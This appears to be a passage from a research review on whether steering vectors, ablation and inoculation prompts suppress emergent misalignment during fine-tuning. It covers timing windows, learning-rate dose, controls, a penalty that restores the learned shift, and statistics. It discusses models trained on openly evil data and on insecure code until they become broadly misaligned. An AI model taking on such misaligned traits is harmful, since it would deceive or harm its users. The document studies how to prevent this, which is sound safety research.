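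| Earlier training | Starting score | Undefended | Steering, ε = 2 | Steering, ε = 9 | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 23.8 |
| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 25.5 |

At ε = 2 all three models ended near 2, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because scores this close to zero leave little room for differences between models. The 100-step and 146-step models also used different random seeds, so the effect of the seed can't be separated from the effect of the earlier training. The starting scores do not rise steadily with the number of steps either, so the models trained for longer did not simply have more of the trait. The fully evil model is the better test because its final scores at moderate strengths were far from both ends of the scale.

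Inoculation prompts seem to depend more on when they start than vectors do. They lowered the score by 10.4 points relative to undefended training when they started after 100 steps, 8.7 after 146 and 4.8 after 439. Grant and colleagues suggest that a prompt works by lowering the loss on the trait data, and a model that has already learned the data has little loss left to lower. A vector creates its own pressure and does not need remaining loss. The seeds also complicate this comparison.

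In these late-start experiments, the steering lasted for a full run of the usual length, with a new learning-rate schedule, so the model had as much opportunity to change as if the steering had started at the beginning. Steering only the second half of a single run would give it about a quarter as much. The experiments therefore show that late steering can work, but not that a short late window would be enough.

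### Windows that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have switched steering or ablation on or off partway through fine-tuning a language model, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues, for example, tried thirteen strengths but did not vary the timing.

Related work on steering during training has the same gap. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used vectors to help a model learn, not to keep it from learning something. The vectors pointed from the model's own answers towards the reference answers in the training data, and stayed on for one whole pass through that data. On three Qwen models and four datasets, the better of the paper's two methods beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. A random vector made a small Qwen model 4.3 percentage points less accurate on school mathematics.

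One of their results does bear on timing. To choose a layer for a new model, they trained for a quarter of a pass at each candidate layer and compared accuracy on held-out examples. This picked the best layer on both models they tried, so the differences between layers must appear early. This does not show that the vector could then be turned off without losing the benefit.

In reinforcement learning, the same researchers use the vector to adjust how strongly training penalizes wrong attempts, without changing the activations. *VSPO* (2026) steers the model while it generates its attempts, using strengths such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Training then compares rewards within each group of attempts. The strength varies among attempts at the same training step, so this provides little evidence about which steps matter.

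Intervention windows would probably have to be longer in reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment appeared in substantially fewer steps with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

### When broad misalignment appears

The evil data contain explicit examples of the trait, and a model can learn it from a single pass over them without the intervention. Broad misalignment can appear much later than the narrow skill when it is only a by-product of narrow training, such as training on insecure code.

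Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured the delay in twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. A model counted as broadly misaligned once the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse. Only two models met this standard with both random seeds, and three more met it with one. The table shows the last checkpoint before the difference became significant, in runs of 40 steps.

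| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task before broad misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that broad misalignment results from training past the point where the task is learned, and that stopping early usually avoids it. They also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same order but a smaller gap. Scores on its test for code vulnerabilities rose above the baseline first, which suggests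 that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before broad misalignment.

Behaviour can change late in training even when the internal change begins early. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise steadily from −6 to −1 over a run, the rate of misaligned answers is 0.2% at the start, 3% halfway and 27% at the end. Nearly all of the increase in the rate falls in the second half, although the log-odds rise at the same pace throughout. A significance test delays the apparent onset further, because it misses small differences.

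There is some direct evidence of such a hidden phase. Under adversarial prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B model behaved much like the fully trained one, so its tendency towards misalignment had apparently formed before ordinary prompts revealed it. This does not happen in every model, since the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse under such prompts than the version trained on secure code.

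Other results suggest that misalignment develops gradually. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment mostly grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and looked for runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. The differences in alignment were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers.

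This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn the task first and become misaligned later. Both could be true if the score on a coding test reaches its ceiling while the training loss is still falling. If so, broad misalignment tracks how closely the model fits its data, and the learning rates matter mainly because they affect that fit. But those experiments changed only the learning-rate schedule, so they do not show that the timing of an activation intervention would be equally unimportant.

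A sharp internal transition would be an obvious place to put a window. According to Rao and colleagues, a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues reported one in a model trained with a rank-1 adapter, whose matrices A and B are each a single vector. To look for it, Rao and colleagues tracked how sharply an adapter vector v changed course during training:

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

The value is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back completely. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not recur in later phases or coincide with the rise in misalignment, which came soon after training on risky advice began. So there is no reliable internal signal yet for when to switch an intervention on.

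The step number is not a reliable guide to the onset either. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of 40 across models, and changing the seed moved it from 24 to 12 for Qwen3-235B, so the same window could fall before the onset in one run and after it in another. On openly malicious data, the evil score rises early even under steering, so windows confined to the second half of training would miss the main period of learning.

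## Which experiment would separate mediation from disruption?

Researchers have varied the strength, the vector and the test context separately, usually with one training run per condition. Nobody appears to have tested each strength in each training window, although this would take only a few hundred processor-hours. The experiment would also need an intervention that restores the learned shift M while the vector stays on, because varying strength and window alone could not separate mediation from disruption.

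### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of the simplest form of each explanation. A dagger (†) marks cells in the same row that contain the same prediction.

| Measurement | Mediation | Generic disruption | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait against strength | Falls † | Falls † | Falls † |
| Harmless learning against strength | Survives strengths that suppress the trait | Falls with the trait † | Falls with the trait † |
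| Random or off-trait vector of equal length | Barely affects the trait | Suppresses the trait as much † | Suppresses the trait as much, if any cue will do † |
| Movement of M, at equal disturbance | Trait follows M | Trait does not follow M † | Trait does not follow M † |
| Early, middle, late and full windows | Full and late windows protect most | Full window protects most; shorter ones protect equally | Only the full window protects much |
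| Vector removed before the end | Trait returns † | Trait returns † | Trait returns † |
| M restored while steering continues | Trait returns | Trait stays low † | Trait stays low † |
| Vector put back at test | Lost harmless habits stay lost † | Lost harmless habits stay lost † | Lost harmless habits return |

All three explanations predict that the trait returns if the intervention is removed early, so the researchers should also record what returns with it. Under mediation, M should rise again with the trait, while under disruption, harmless learning should recover too. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* leaves a similar question open because, after fine-tuning restored behaviour that steering had suppressed, it did not re-apply the steering to check whether the same direction still controlled that behaviour.

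Comparing values of M helps only between runs with similar disturbance, because the weights adjust to offset any constant vector, whether or not the feature causes the trait.

The control vectors cannot rule out that the model ties the trait to a cue with a related meaning. Adding the vector back at test time can check for this if the researchers measure the harmless habits the model lost instead of the trait, and if the vector does not produce those habits in the original model.

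*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a related result for prompts, in which some of the protection against broad misalignment remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test. This would not happen if the model had merely tied the whole behaviour to the prompt. The test should also use many different system prompts, as the definition in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* requires.

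### The design

The experiment should start with Qwen2.5-7B and the evil data written in capitals. It should teach a second harmless lesson, such as a set of new facts, in separate examples so that this lesson is not paired with malice.

The experiment crosses four factors:

- **Strength:** 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 6 and 9, the non-zero values in Grant and colleagues' capitals sweep.
- **Window:** early, middle, late, early plus middle, middle plus late, and full.
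- **Vector:** evil, sycophancy, random and scrambled, all of equal length.
- **Seed:** the same five in every condition, plus one undefended run for each.

To make the scrambled vector, the researcher follows the usual recipe for a persona vector but shuffles the "evil" and "neutral" labels before averaging. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why a random vector is not enough as a control. Eftekharizadeh gave models a hint naming a wrong answer, then tested whether their later explanations drew on it. In one model, intervening along a direction that encoded the hint had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry, in all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Random directions can miss the ways activations ordinarily vary, and a fitted direction may pick these up regardless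 of its labels.

A single random or scrambled vector might be unusual by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a result with a distribution of randomized versions, so each seed should have its own random vector and shuffle.

The researchers should fix the strengths, the layer, the judge and the measure of M before they see any results. Eftekharizadeh points out that if researchers keep raising the strength until an effect appears, finding one proves little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared defensible ways of analysing the same model behaviour. In 27% of pairs, the two analyses gave different bands of layers as responsible, even with the size of the circuit held fixed.

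Grant and colleagues set a useful precedent when they repeated their main experiments with the loss computed only on the model's replies. They decided beforehand, for example, that steering had to lower the score for an existing evil trait by at least 30 points. The score was 92.5 with undefended training and 44.2 with steering.

### Matching the dose across windows

In the toy model, steering at step t pulls the weight down by the learning rate times the strength, so a natural measure of dose is

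D = Σ η_t ε_t

with the sum running over the steps in the window. On Grant and colleagues' declining schedule, the first, middle and last thirds of the 439 steps carry about 54%, 34% and 11% of the summed learning rate.

In the toy model, matching windows by step count can be badly misleading. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over many small steps and sums to 3. The table shows how much the final weight falls if we steer at ε = 1 in one window, and how much it falls if we instead stop learning in that window.

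| Intervention | Windows matched by | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Steps | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Steering | Dose | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Learning stopped | Steps | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Learning stopped | Dose | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the windows are equally long, steering seems to have a sensitive period in the middle of training, and stopping learning seems to matter ten times as much early as late. Neither pattern reflects anything about the trait. When the doses are equal, steering's effect rises towards the end of training and the effect of stopping learning is the same throughout, as the two explanations predict.

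On Grant and colleagues' schedule, windows with equal doses would cover roughly steps 1–86, 87–189 and 190–439. The learning rates in each window add up to about the same total as in one of their complete one-pass runs. Keeping the windows equally long and raising the strength in the late one would be a mistake, because matching a dose of ε = 2 in the first third would take about ε = 9.5 in the last, far above the strength at which the full-length runs stopped learning the capitals.

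This measure of dose is only approximate for a real network. Grant and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so doubling the strength does not double how far the weights move. Nobody seems to have tested summed learning rate as a dose measure for steering. Researchers should also record how far the weights move in each window, and run the control vectors in the same windows.

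### Restoring the shift while steering continues

Changing M without touching the vector requires a further term in the loss. One possibility is

L_total = L + λ(m − m*)²

L is the ordinary loss with the vector present, and m is the model's mean position along the evil direction in a second pass without the vector. The target m* is the position the undefended run with the same seed had reached at the same step. If λ is large enough, M follows its undefended course even while the vector is on. Neutralizing the gradient does not guarantee this. The fixed target should also prevent the runaway that Grant and colleagues saw when they forced the sign of the gradient for three passes.

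If the trait returns, its suppression probably depended on keeping M small. But the penalty may have side effects of its own, so a comparison run should apply a penalty of similar size along a random direction. Restoring M while training on harmless answers would show whether the shift can create malice by itself or only together with the malicious data.

A null result would be harder to interpret, because the network might satisfy the penalty by shifting its average activation in a way that doesn't affect later layers. Steering the finished model at several strengths would help show whether this had happened.

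### Why one trained model is one observation

Answers from one model do not show how much training runs vary, so the analysis should treat each trained model as one data point, using its average score.

Grant and colleagues' four one-pass steered runs should have been equivalent, so the spread in their evil scores gives a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Sampling of answers accounts for about 2 points, which leaves about 4 for variation between runs (variances add, not standard deviations). Even with 2,000 answers, a score from one model would therefore have a standard error of about 4 points. Using five models with 200 answers each would reduce it to about 2.

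Four runs are too few to estimate run-to-run noise reliably, and *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns against borrowing an estimate from a different training recipe. The five seeds in each condition would provide an estimate for the recipe being tested.

Claims that a control vector does nothing need their own test, because a non-significant difference may only mean there were too few runs. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used a margin of 3 percentage points to show that inoculation worked about equally well on different base models. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, no result could pass at that margin. A harmless control vector should leave the evil score near its ceiling, where runs seem to vary by only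 about 1 point, so the test is feasible there.

### Testing for a trend and for a reversal

Suppose that three models at each of four strengths get these invented trait scores:

| Strength | Scores | Mean | Best non-increasing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 61, 64 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 29, 32, 35 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 15, 16, 20 | 17 | 19 |
| 6 | 17, 22, 24 | 21 | 19 |

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test checks for an overall trend without assuming a particular curve. Across all pairs of models trained at different strengths, it counts how often the model with weaker steering scores higher. Here that happens in 46 of 54 pairs. With no trend, the expected count would be 27 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 46 is 2.7 standard deviations above chance (p ≈ 0.003). The test assumes that all the models are independent. If the same seeds recur at every strength, Page's test is more suitable because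 it ranks the strengths within each seed.

A trend can be significant even if some increases in strength don't help. In this example, the mean rises from 17 to 21 between the last two strengths. Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never rises by averaging the means of neighbouring strengths that are out of order, so the last two values both become 19. The researcher can then test whether the data depart from that curve by more than the normal variation between runs. The rise of 4 points has a standard error of 2.5, so chance could easily explain it.

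The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test to check for a reversal. It splits the strengths at a breakpoint, fits a straight line on each side, and requires the two slopes to have opposite signs and both be statistically significant. With a break at strength 3, the slopes are −22 and +1.3 points per unit of strength. The second is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so these data do not establish a reversal. Simonsohn's method includes a procedure for choosing the breakpoint, which keeps researchers from picking the one that best suits their claim. The test would be useful for the rise in attack success that Tang and colleagues saw on Llama at high strengths, once someone has repeated the runs with several seeds.

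Floor effects complicate all of these comparisons. A window that lowers a score from 50 to 20 looks ten times as effective in points as one that lowers it from 5 to 2, but the drops in log-odds are 1.4 and 0.9, and log-odds are unreliable for scores near zero. The main comparison between windows should therefore use strengths from 1 to 2.5, where full-length steering left evil scores between about 20 and 60. Higher strengths can show where harmless learning breaks down.

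A regression across the trained models comes closer to distinguishing the explanations:

log-odds of the trait = a + bM + cH

H is the share of harmless learning that the intervention removed. Mediation predicts a clearly positive b and a c near zero, while disruption predicts a clearly negative c and a b near zero. The regression can distinguish the two explanations because the windows change M and H in different proportions. However, errors in measuring M would shrink b and could make disruption look more important than it is. M and H are also results of training, so something else could influence both of them and the trait. The runs that restore M are therefore the stronger test.

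### What it would cost

The full grid has 8 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 960 runs. Grant and colleagues report 15 minutes of training per run, so training would take 240 hours on one H100. Including evaluation, their roughly 450 runs took about 150 hours, or 20 minutes each. At that rate the grid would take 320 hours on one H100, or 40 hours on eight. A judge would have to score 192,000 answers, as many as Grant and colleagues had a second model re-score. The undefended runs would add little. Restoring M at three strengths would take 45 runs, including the random-direction and harmless-data comparisons, and these would be slower because of the second pass.

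A smaller version of the experiment would keep most of the information. The evil vector needs all eight strengths and all six windows, which makes 240 runs. The three control vectors could use three strengths and four windows each, which adds 180 runs. Training would take 105 hours in total.

Experiments on finished models already use much larger grids. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried 16,200 combinations of settings when they steered attention heads. They did not need a new training run for each one, but compute alone does not explain why nobody has tried even a small grid during training.

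### Can controls ever exclude every other route?

The evil vector might still act through a feature that nobody has measured, however many control vectors a researcher tries. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that experiments only narrow the possible explanations to a set that cannot be distinguished with the available interventions. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetized. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

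The worry has a precedent in interpretability research. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, discuss an experiment in which changing what looked like the right direction altered a model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect. They argue that a successful intervention identifies the mechanism only under further assumptions, such as the absence of parallel routes. They audited 30 interpretability papers, relying mainly on the abstracts, and found none with a dedicated section for these assumptions.

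Lin and Liu want researchers to state each assumption together with a test of it, or with a finding that would count against it. For this experiment, the list might be:

- The vector affects the trait only through M. Different trait scores at the same M but different strengths would count against this.
- The harmless habits are about as easy to disturb as the trait. A random vector that removed the capitals and left the trait would count against this.
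- Windows with equal doses give the weights an equal push. Very unequal movement of the weights would count against this.
- Restoring M leaves other learning alone. A change in how well the model learns new facts would count against this.

Restoring M does not require a complete list, though the objection is right that no list of this kind can be complete. Steering at ε = 2 lowered the evil score on the data in capitals by 61 points. If restoring M recovered 51 of those points, all the other routes together would account for about 10, including any that nobody had thought of. This estimate still depends on the last assumption in the list, which researchers can at least test.

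To fit the rest of the results, an unknown route would also have to respond to the evil vector but not the scrambled one, change with the window as M does, and lose its effect when M returns to normal. Such a route would be hard to distinguish from part of the targeted feature.

A failed test would prove less than a successful one. Eftekharizadeh argues that failing a control shows only that an effect is "not established" for the layer, strength and measure tested, since the same feature might act elsewhere. A successful test would also support claims only about the conditions it covered. For example, evidence for mediation on openly malicious answers would not show how steering works against the broad misalignment that comes from insecure code.
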